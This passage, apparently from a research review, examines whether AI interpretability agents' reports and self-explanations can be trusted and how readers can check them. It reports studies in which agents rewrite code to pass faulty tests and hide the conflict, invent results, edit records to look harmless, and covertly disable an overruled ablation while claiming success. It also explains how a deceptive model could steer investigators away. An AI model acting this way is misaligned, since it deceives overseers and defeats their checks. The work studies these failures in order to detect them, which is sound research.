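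Ozer and Nti (2026) studied many more cases under controlled conditions in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never broke the rules, and they reported the conflict in 238 of 240 runs. The other five models broke the rules in 467 of 600 runs, usually by changing their code to satisfy the faulty test. Such an agent could truthfully report that all tests passed, but its report would not be evidence that the code met the specification.

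Two AI judges read the agents' reasoning and final reports in these 467 runs. In 97% of them, the reasoning recognised the conflict. What the agents then told the user depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Runs that broke the rules | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 | 32 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 | 16 |
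| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 | 98 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 159 runs, or 34%. In most of the remaining runs, the agent made only a partial disclosure, such as mentioning a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. In 101 runs, the agent falsely reported that the code followed the specification.

The judges also coded whether the reasoning included a decision to leave the conflict out of the report. This would be more direct evidence of intent, but the main results table counts the broader category of agents that knew about the conflict and did not disclose it. An agent might recognise a conflict, decide that the tests take priority, and see nothing worth reporting. The original instructions allowed this reading. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification took priority and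 any conflict should be reported, no model broke the rules in 280 runs, and the agents reported the conflict in 279.

That result suggests that ambiguity caused most of the rule-breaking. Ambiguity is a less convincing excuse for the silence, especially since in 163 of the 467 runs the agent's reasoning included whether a grader or reviewer would notice. This part of the coding has weaknesses, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash supply only summaries of their reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two judges, and no person checked the results.

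The study also gives some evidence that agents take expected checks into account. In half of the original runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change. With this warning, Kimi K3 broke the rules in 26 of 60 runs instead of 57, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 97% to 75%. DeepSeek and Qwen broke the rules about as often as before, but when they did, they considered detection in their reasoning much more often (53% with the warning against 18% without it for DeepSeek, and 62% against 17% for Qwen).

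Other false accounts concern work that never happened. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that agents running on 11 popular models guessed results, substituted other sources for unavailable ones and fabricated files. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of incidents outside the laboratory, includes an AI that presented invented results for a trading strategy it had never tested. It later said it had done this "to sound authoritative". Such a confession is weak evidence of motive, because the AI may have invented the explanation too.

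An agent may also alter the record of what it did. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a 2026 cybersecurity test in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people had asked these agents to hack and put them in permissive environments, so talk of agents "going rogue" obscures human decisions. Her argument explains the hacking better than the cover-up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because agents from several developers have repeatedly taken routes that nobody authorised.

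### Unprompted deception in interpretability work

There is no known case of an interpretability agent deceiving its readers in real research without someone setting up the situation. This is weak reassurance, because successful deception would leave no obvious trace and a suspicious finding can have an innocent origin. Lermen and colleagues mention a feature in a public sparse autoencoder that was labeled "Portuguese events", although it was relevant to cyberattacks and ablating it reduced the model's ability to carry them out. A deceptive agent might have chosen such a label, but they think deception is an unlikely explanation.

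Broader tests of AI safety research have also found little sabotage. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports no spontaneous sabotage by four Claude models across 297 simulated research scenarios. In a separate test, the models were given unfinished work in which earlier reasoning and actions already showed an intent to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases its reasoning did not match what it told the user. All four models could tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they would in practice.

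The closest case comes from a fictional scenario by Lynch and colleagues, in which an agent had to run a training job that would ablate certain concepts inside a model. In the backstory, colleagues had overruled the agent's objection to the job. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the ablation do nothing, then reported that the job had completed successfully. Its reasoning is unusually direct evidence of intent. The agent reasoned that colleagues would probably restart a cancelled job, so it decided to intervene subtly. It later considered mentioning the change in its summary but chose not to.

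Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. Several of those ten interfered without permission but told the team. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary research, because the researchers had searched for a scenario that would produce this behaviour and Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The agent was also reporting on a training job, not making a claim about a mechanism. Still, its summary would have led a reader to believe that an ablation had been run when it had not. The agent admitted the change only when the fictional project lead asked whether the run had used the approved settings and whether the summary had left out any local changes.

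## Whether a model can be trusted to report its own mechanisms

Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted that it had disabled the ablation when asked directly. If models answered questions about their own workings this readily, an interpretability agent running on the model it studies could save a lot of effort by describing how that model works. The description would be useful only if the model knows its mechanisms and reports them truthfully, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. An honest model that doesn't know which attention heads it uses may give a plausible guess, and a model that knows its mechanisms well may leave out the part that matters.

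Privileged access is a model's supposed ability to know things about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour could not. An agent doesn't gain it just by studying a copy of itself. When an agent running on Claude patches attention heads in another copy of Claude, its evidence comes from the tools, and an agent running on a different model would get the same numbers. Privileged access would matter only if the agent's account drew on information that did not come from the tools.

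### Matching the behaviour and being caused by it

A report can be accurate without depending on the thing it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its training taught it to, not because it examined its own architecture. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes.

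Claude accurately listed the heads in GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, but it had learned the list from text. A future model could likewise learn about its own circuits from papers on an earlier version, and would give the same account after further training had changed them. Comparing a report with the model's behaviour tests only whether the report is faithful. To test whether it is grounded, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the report changes too.

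Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could work out from its own earlier output. A model that has just given several strange answers might infer that someone has jailbroken it, but so could anyone reading the transcript. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, set a stricter standard, counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. Without this condition, they argue, a person who wakes up, looks at a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly reports a fever would count as introspecting. This is the most useful standard for readers of interpretability reports, since a self-report that is no more reliable than outside study gives them no reason to accept the extra risks of relying on it.

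### Signs of privileged access

Early evidence concerned models' behaviour. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts predicted those responses better than other models trained on the same facts. Later experiments look at models' internals.

Lindsey used concept injection to test whether Claude models could detect changes to their own activations. To get the activation pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt about dust and subtracted the average for other words. This pattern was then added to the model's activations while the model was asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and identified the concept before mentioning it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect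 one.

There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, and a successful detection favours a real injection by at least about 7 to 1. Denials are much weaker evidence. If every failure had been a denial, a denial would favour "nothing injected" by only 1.25 to 1. Lindsey selected the layer and strength that worked best, but the model could hardly have named so many concepts correctly by chance at any layer.

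The prompt also gave the model a lot of help. In a similar test, the prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts and will do so on half the trials. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it was aware of the injected concept. Even successful reports may contain invented details, such as the claim that an injected thought felt "overly intense". Noticing an injected concept is also much easier than explaining how several components work together to produce an answer.

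Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to mechanism claims. They trained language models to predict the results of standard interpretability experiments. In one task, the model reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and has to say whether patching in certain activations from "Rome is the capital of" would change the answer, and to what. In another, it has to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if someone removed a hint. The model under study was Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

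| Model making the predictions | Patching results predicted exactly | Effects of removing a hint predicted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made the biggest difference, but the model also predicted its own results better than a model from another family did. In a third task, models described features of Llama-3.1-8B. A trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, but two close relatives of the Llama model scored 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage therefore seems to come from similar activations, with little or no added benefit from being the same model. Li, Guo and colleagues likewise found that explanations improved as the explaining model's activations became more similar to those of the model it described.

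A self-explanation would be more convincing if it stayed accurate as the model changed. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how removing a cue would change its response. The correct answers in the training data all described the original model, but the model's behaviour drifted during training, so some explanations that fitted the original model no longer fitted the current one. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for multiple-choice hints, 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63% for refusals.

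This happened only when the training also penalised large changes in behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues also patched activations at many places in the network and compared the effects on the model's answers with those on its explanations. The correlation was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.527 without it, which is good evidence that the answers and explanations came to share much of the same computation. However, the explanations cover only which parts of the input matter, not heads or circuits.

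Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with random hidden preferences. For one character, Gregor Samsa, the model chooses between washing machines that differ in noise, price and other attributes. The researchers then asked the model, which had never been trained to explain itself, how much weight each character gives to each attribute.

After 1,000 training steps, the model chose well but could not yet describe its choices accurately. The preferences implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the hidden ones, but its stated preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with those implied by its choices. By step 3,000, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Good choices at step 1,000 would therefore have been a poor reason to trust the model's explanation of them. Smaller versions of Qwen3 never learned to report their preferences accurately.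 The 4B and 8B models learned to choose well, but their stated preferences ended up negatively correlated with those implied by their choices, so their reports tended to be the opposite of what they did.

The researchers also looked for a way to detect grounding without reading the report. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the self-reports, and compared the two patterns. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.34 in 32 faithful models and 0.08 in 32 unfaithful ones. This is promising, but they built all the faithful models on the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier one, so some other difference between the checkpoints could explain part of the gap.

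### Tests that found no privileged access

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for similarity between models. They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences is better English. They also directly measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. If a model has privileged access, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point.

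Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The models were good at both tasks, but their answers often disagreed with their own probabilities. One model's answers predicted another's probabilities better when the two models were more similar, with no extra benefit when they were the same model. The Llama results of Li, Guo and colleagues look much the same in this respect.

In their other study, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They did no better on their own sentences than on other models' sentences. This is a rather weak test of access to internal states, because temperature is normally applied after the network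 has computed its scores for the next word, so the network may have had nothing to detect.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models can detect changes to their own internals. Ferrara altered the activations or other internal parts of eight open-weight models while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked them whether anything had changed. Sham trials, with no alteration, served as a comparison. The score was the probability that a model would rate an alteration as more likely in a real trial than in a sham one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials.

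The models have at most 15 billion parameters, so this does not contradict Lindsey's results for much larger Claude models. Ferrara notes that an intervention may simply make a model more likely to say yes, a criticism that does apply to concept injection. Lindsey checked this by injecting concepts during unrelated questions to which the answer was normally no, and found no increase in yes answers. The objection is therefore weaker for Claude Opus 4.1, but it is still a reason to distrust any experiment that reports detections without a comparable control.

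A tool can also seem to read a model's internals on tests that don't require it to. Several methods use a second language model, called a verbaliser, to turn activations into text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined benchmarks that ask for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the original prompt. A trained verbaliser given Llama's activations averaged 0.64, as did the same Llama model given only the original prompt and the question. With a Mistral model, reading the prompt worked slightly better (0.68 against 0.61).

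A verbaliser can therefore pass these tests by recovering the prompt from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. In another experiment, the verbaliser had knowledge that the subject model lacked, and it often reported this knowledge as if it came from the subject. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a similar problem with facts that a Qwen model had learned but would not state. The tool for reading the model's activations was a further-trained copy of that model, so it had already learned the facts, and it answered more readily when given no activations.

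There is some evidence for privileged access, but it is narrow. Without training for the task, models usually do badly, though Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes notices a change under favourable conditions. Training can make a model quite accurate about particular experiments. None of these studies shows a model correctly describing one of its own circuits without help from outside experiments.

### Information that never reaches the report

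Ferrara's models failed to report the alterations even though their activations contained the necessary information. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could tell real alterations from sham ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. A probe may find information that the model has no way to use, but Ferrara also trained a model to report such alterations, and it classified all 100 real and all 100 sham trials correctly. Another model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was noticeably less confident when an alteration had occurred. Similarly, in one of Lindsey's failed trials, Claude denied noticing any injected thought after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

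The clearest example comes from activation oracles, which are verbalisers trained to answer free-form questions about a model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which each copy has a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gives hints without saying it. They then built oracles from three kinds of model and tested whether they could name a copy's secret word. On copies trained only on the game and willing to give hints, the oracle built from ordinary Qwen3-8B named the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles built from copies with a different secret word from the copy being read, and 35% for oracles built from copies with the same secret word.

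The last group had seemed the most promising, since these oracles had the most experience with the kind of model they were reading. But they failed specifically on the word they had been trained on. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" missed "leaf" but could still report "moon". A linear probe could still find "leaf" inside the oracle, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers partly restored its ability to say the word. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and these models were harder for every oracle to read.

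In their post about *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that a tool that can find a problem won't necessarily report it. They also found that the failing oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers, so a reader can't rely on low confidence as a warning.

A model can also be honest but lack the knowledge to describe itself accurately. At step 1,000 of Atkinson and colleagues' training, the model described Gregor Samsa's preferences poorly because the information was apparently in the wrong place for the parts of the network that produce self-reports. Nothing suggests that the model was hiding those preferences, and making it more honest would not have helped.

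Training a model to explain itself doesn't show that it is truthful either. Li, Guo and colleagues trained and tested their models on questions whose answers they could obtain by experiment. A model could learn to answer all such questions correctly and still conceal something when nobody can check its answers. The researchers warn that a model that understands its own workings better might also be better at deceiving people.

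### Oracles without a safe model to start from

Researchers usually test activation oracles under favourable conditions. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* explains that all its oracles were trained on the original model, before further training gave the subject model its secret or fault. *Activation Oracles significantly underperform without a safe base model* (Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues, August 2026) examines what happens when that original model is unavailable.

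They used small OLMo-2 models trained to have one of two quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They had seven models for each quirk, trained by different methods. They built one oracle from a model with each quirk and another from a model with neither, and gave the oracles activations from prompts unrelated to the quirks. A language model then tried to identify the quirk from the oracles' answers. They also repeated the secret-word test with models based on Google's Gemma 2.

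MINT Research's *Activation oracles miss the quirk built into their own base model* gives the results, reading the first two rows approximately from the post's charts:

| What the oracle had to find | Built from a model without any quirk | Built from a model with a different quirk or word | Built from a model with the same quirk or word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for Italian food | 65% | 57% | 19% |
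| Fixation on submarines | 69% | 70% | 3% |
| Secret word, from requests for hints | 39% | 27% | 22% |
| Secret word, from direct requests to reveal it | 10% | 6% | 3% |

The first two rows exaggerate the problem somewhat. In these tests, the researchers subtracted the activations of the oracle's original model, and if both models had the same quirk, the subtraction would have removed some of the evidence for it. When they used the raw activations, all the oracles did badly but ranked in the same order. The oracle from the model without a quirk found the food preference about 23% of the time, and the food oracle found it about 12% of the time. For submarines, the figures were about 23% and zero.

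Fornasiere and colleagues suggest an explanation that involves no motive. Roughly, the activations of a model with a quirk on a prompt $x$ are

$$h(x)\approx \mu+\delta(x)+q(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average activation, $\delta(x)$ reflects the content of the prompt, and $q(x)$ is the contribution of the quirk, which is present to some degree on every prompt. The oracle's training questions are all about the content of the prompt. No correct answer ever depends on $\mu$ or $q(x)$, so the oracle learns to ignore both. An oracle trained on a model without the quirk never learns to ignore $q(x)$ and can still report it.

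They offer this as an intuition, without proof. The secret-word results might instead occur because the oracle inherits a habit of not saying the word. But nobody trained the Italian-food models to keep their preference secret, so inherited secrecy can't easily explain their results.

The models were small. Fornasiere and colleagues also call their experiment a worst case, because each quirk was fully developed before they built the oracle. An oracle built from an earlier checkpoint might do better, but some faults may arise during a model's initial training, when no earlier version is both capable and free of the fault. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle works when it is built from the model it examines. An interpretability agent that uses an oracle should tell its readers which model the oracle was built from.

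### Self-study compared with study by another model

An agent that studies its own model may have a stake in the result. If it finds a harmful tendency, developers may retrain the model, restrict it or ablate the relevant features. The Claude judges that mislabelled Claude's refusals had a similar conflict of interest, but nobody seems to have tested whether models also misreport claims about their own mechanisms.

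A more basic problem is that a model reporting on a copy of itself shares any flaw in that copy's values. Suppose a model has a hidden goal. A copy of it would find the goal in 90% of honest investigations, but has a 50% chance of concealing it instead. The copy will then report "no hidden goal" 55% of the time. Assuming no false alarms, this report favours the absence of a goal by only 1.8 to 1. A different model that finds 60% of hidden goals, but has no reason to conceal them, would provide better evidence, at 2.5 to 1. The copy's report is stronger evidence only if the copy would conceal the goal less than a third of the time. If it would always conceal the goal, a clean report provides no evidence, however skilled the copy is.

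These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much self-knowledge would have to contribute to offset the conflict of interest. In Li, Guo and colleagues' patching experiment, the self-explaining model led the other model by only 10 percentage points. The lead was 25 points for hints, but in the feature task closely related models did as well as the model itself.

Using a related model does not avoid the problem entirely, because models with similar activations often share training data and may share faults too. The best choice may be an earlier version of the same model, from before the suspected fault appeared, which would have much of the useful similarity without the fault. Researchers normally build activation oracles this way, and the results of Fornasiere and colleagues show what can go wrong when they can't.

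A model from another company is less likely to share any hidden goal the subject model has, or to have an interest in protecting it. It could still have other reasons to mislead, and it can make the same mistakes, since AI reviewers' errors are correlated. It may understand the subject model less well, but it can use the same experimental tools, and current evidence suggests these matter more than self-knowledge.

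The conflict of interest doesn't make all self-study equally suspect. If a model reports a fault in itself that could lead to its retraining, concealment is no longer a concern and the finding deserves attention, although the model may still be wrong.

### Self-reports as hypotheses

One could accept all this and still use self-reports as a source of ideas. On this view, it doesn't matter why a model suggests that two of its heads can replace each other, because an ablation will show whether they can. Li, Guo and colleagues similarly see self-explanations as a fast way to explore a model's internals, but one that researchers must check with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

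A model's suggestions about its own mechanisms could greatly reduce the number of experiments an agent has to run, even if most of the suggestions are wrong. Suppose only one of GPT-2 small's 10,296 pairs of heads jointly performs some function. An agent that tests pairs at random would need about 5,100 joint ablations on average to find it. If a model could suggest pairs, and each suggestion had a 20% chance of being right, the agent would need only about five. Nobody has shown that a model can name its own heads this well.

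The training also takes fairly little data. Li, Guo and colleagues' self-explaining model reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the available training features. An agent could use such a model to draft descriptions of thousands of features, then run experiments only on the ones that matter. But the training answers came from existing interpretability methods, so the model may learn those methods' mistakes.

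This approach works for claims that something exists, such as "these two heads back each other up", but not for claims that nothing else exists. If a model reports that no other heads are involved, checking the claim could require the whole search that the self-report was meant to replace. Claims of absence are often the important ones for safety, because people want to know that a model has no hidden goal or second route to a harmful answer.

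The model's suggestions also influence which experiments the agent runs. A deceptive model could hide a mechanism by proposing ten others that are real but unimportant. All ten would pass their tests, leaving the agent less time and computing power to look elsewhere. An honest model whose self-report misses the mechanism could have the same effect. The agent should choose some experiments without seeing the self-report, and tell the reader how many of the model's suggestions it tested and how many failed. It can also ablate everything the model listed. If the behaviour survives, the list is incomplete, but even if the behaviour disappears, it may also have depended on parts the model left out.

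## What each kind of check rules out and what it leaves open

A reader who can't rely on a model's account of its own mechanisms has to check an agent's report in other ways. The value of a passed check depends on what the agent could have done wrong and still passed.

In the earlier example, an agent tests its description of an attention head on 40 random prompts, finds that it fits 17, and reports only ten of those. The reader could check the report in five ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: rerun the ten prompts, trace the reported numbers to the agent's files, try new prompts, compare the report with a plan and a full run record, or replay the whole investigation. Another model could do any of these checks for the reader, so the value of its review depends largely on what it can access.

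### Rerunning the reported experiments

To rerun an experiment, the reader needs the code, the prompts, the same version of the subject model and any random seeds. Developers often leave some of these out. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 AI research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% with the seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

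A successful rerun rules out invented and miscopied results. Rerunning with a different seed can also expose a result that depended on luck. But the agent in the example would pass this check no matter how many times the reader reran its ten prompts.

Mistakes in the code also go undetected. In the acronym project, for instance, the agent's own code would have used the same 20 examples every time.

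Rerunning an analysis usually takes little time. In *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026), AI agents chose and ran statistical analyses, and choosing an analysis sometimes took up to 157,000 times as long as running its code. A rerun saves that time by skipping the agent's search for an analysis, which is where selection happens.

### Tracing each number to its source

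An agent can report a real number that came from a different experiment than the one it describes. To check for this, the reader needs the agent's result files, with labels that show what each number measures.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested how well agents' papers match their files. Scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed follow-up studies to 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted all 15 and submitted their papers with code and logs. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each submission four times against a checklist.

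Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the integrity gate. One failed item was enough to fail a paper, but the failures were often serious. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. The agent presented hard-coded values as computed results in only two papers.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined where the unsupported numbers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand and excluded 45 that were not results, such as chosen settings. Of the remaining 211, 53 lacked support, and 47 of those appeared in the agent's files for a different experiment, metric or run. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers came from elsewhere in the files in this way.

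One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another reported an overhead of 1.57 times, but the only 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. A similar mistake in an interpretability report would be to attribute a real ablation effect to the wrong attention head.

A simple test that looks for a reported number anywhere in the files accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contain so many numbers that matches are easy to find. A supported number is therefore at most about 1.15 times as likely to match as an unsupported one. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues slightly altered reported values to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

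Their stricter checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entry in the files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten nearby values and certifies the original only if it scores better than all of them. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified had the right source.

The checker certified only about 23% of the numbers. Most of those it didn't certify were traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a failure to certify is not good evidence that a number is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised nearly all the supported numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. The two worked best together. In the data not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted had the right source.

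The checker doesn't need a language model, but large result files slow it down. It finished checking 102 of the 135 submissions. Another 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, and most of the remaining 18 were too large to store.

Even a perfect trace would not expose the agent that hid 30 prompts, because its ten results all came from the experiment it described. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a similar case from another benchmark, InnovationEval, where agents repeated nearly the same training run many times, submitted the best result for each dataset, and disclosed little or none of this. Each result came from a real run, but little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

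### Testing the description on new prompts

A reader with access to the subject model can draw new prompts after the agent has committed to its description. The prompts should come from a source that the agent doesn't control, and the reader should decide in advance what counts as a failure. If the description fails on a fraction $q$ of the prompts in that source, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all fit is

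$$(1-q)^n.$$

This check exposes the agent in the example. The agent's description fails on 58% of prompts, so it has almost no chance of fitting all ten that the reader draws.

Rare failures are much harder to find:

| How often the description fails | Chance that ten prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.02% | 4 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
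| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

For small $q$, the number in the last column is about $3/q$. This number is correct only if the reader recognises every failure. If a scoring program misses one failure in five, finding a 1% failure rate takes 373 prompts instead of 299.

If a description fits all 299 random prompts it is tested on, the reader can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Whether that is good enough depends on how the description will be used. If a model handles a million requests a day, a description that fails on 0.1% of them will be wrong about a thousand times a day.

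Few descriptions of a head fit every prompt, so estimating how often a description fits is often more useful than searching for the first failure. If it fits 42 of 100 random prompts, the true rate is probably between 32% and 52%. This estimate summarizes the head much better than any number of chosen examples.

The calculation applies only to the kind of prompts the reader samples. A reader who drew 299 sentences about Mary and John giving each other things would learn very little about how the same head behaves on news articles or computer code. More prompts from the same source wouldn't help. If a behaviour appears only after a particular password that the source never contains, $q$ is zero for that source and no sample size will reveal the behaviour.

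Sampling separately from different kinds of text can catch failures that a random sample may miss. Suppose legal documents make up 1% of a corpus and the description fails on all of them but nowhere else. A random sample needs 299 prompts for a 95% chance of including a legal document, while a reader who chooses to test one will find the failure with a single prompt. But it is hard to know which kinds of text to try.

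Testing a description on new prompts also checks only its predictions. If two mechanisms would produce the same results on every prompt, as with the rival explanations of the small XOR network, descriptions of both will pass.

Simple tests are cheap to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that trying another configuration in a behavioural experiment on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Ablation and patching need extra passes through the subject model for each prompt, so the compute required rises with the number of components.

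### Fixing the plan and keeping the full record

When experiments are easy to run, researchers can also try many versions and report only one. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. She used 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other choices, and the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick combinations that showed anchoring in three models and present them as a robustness check, even though most of the other combinations gave different results.

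Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers commit publicly to their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. Researchers using Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents specify the exact model version, full prompts, settings, main outcome, statistical test, and rules for excluding responses. They must also separate planned tests from exploratory ones.

An interpretability agent's plan could name the component it will test, the source and number of prompts, the ablation method, the metric, and the result that would count against its claim. If the agent had committed to 40 prompts, a reader could see that a report on ten of them was incomplete. The reader would know how much evidence to expect, which is what makes scepticism work in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

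The plan is useful only if somebody compares it with what happened. Lee and colleagues describe an agent, Claude Fable 5, that planned to test four families of functions at two sizes, but its launch program included only one of the sizes. The agent then wrote a completion check that took its list of expected runs from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although the agent had never started four of the planned ones.

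A complete run record shows what a plan can't, which is the tests that the agent added, abandoned or repeated. It would reveal the 30 missing prompts even without a plan. Agents often fail to keep such records, even when told to. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files, which included plans written before the experiments, training logs and records of attempted work.

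*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a working system that combines plans with records. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol chooses a research question about a societal problem, runs the study on a laptop and writes a paper. It has 12 hours for the first draft and two more to respond to a review.

The agent must commit its plans to version control before it runs the experiments that use them. Its records, which it adds to but does not overwrite, include a timeline, every call to another AI model, and the evidence for each claim, with a note on whether the claim is exploratory. A single program regenerates the paper's numbers, tables and figures without using AI. A reviewer running on Claude Opus 5.5 then works on a copy of the files, reruns the study and checks that the plans came before the results.

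These records show the order of events only if the agent keeps them honestly. The agent stores them in its own working directory, so a deceptive agent could run an experiment and write the plan afterwards. A log kept by a separate program, which the agent can't edit, would be stronger evidence.

Selection can also happen before the record begins. Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during piloting, because someone who tried 15 prompts may have registered the one that gave the expected result. Fujimura's own study, for example, had 13 development runs before the evaluation, and the instructions changed between them. The evaluation consisted of four preregistered runs and an earlier pilot. Fujimura decided to count the pilot after seeing three of the later results, and reports this as a deviation from the plan.

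An agent could ablate 20 components, find one apparent effect, and only then register a plan to test that component. If it reuses the same prompts, the registered test will repeat the result even if it was due to chance. With new prompts, a component that does nothing has only the usual 5% chance of passing. Readers therefore need to know whether the agent had already seen the test data when it wrote the plan.

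### Replaying the agent

A run record shows what the agent did with the results it got, but not what it would have done with different ones. Unlike a human researcher, an AI agent can start again from the same instructions with no memory of its first attempt, and Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure selection.

In the first experiment, agents received 100 simulated datasets about an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and were asked for one compelling, defensible finding. They could choose among nine outcomes, two follow-up dates and various groups of participants. A test fixed in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%. The request for a compelling finding encouraged selection, so these rates may not apply to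 more neutral instructions.

To correct a result, the researchers estimate how much the agent's choice of analysis depended on getting a good p-value. If the reported p-value is $u$, the selection multiplier is

$$\lambda=\frac{P(\text{agent chooses this analysis}\mid \text{its p-value is at most }u)}{P(\text{agent chooses this analysis})},$$

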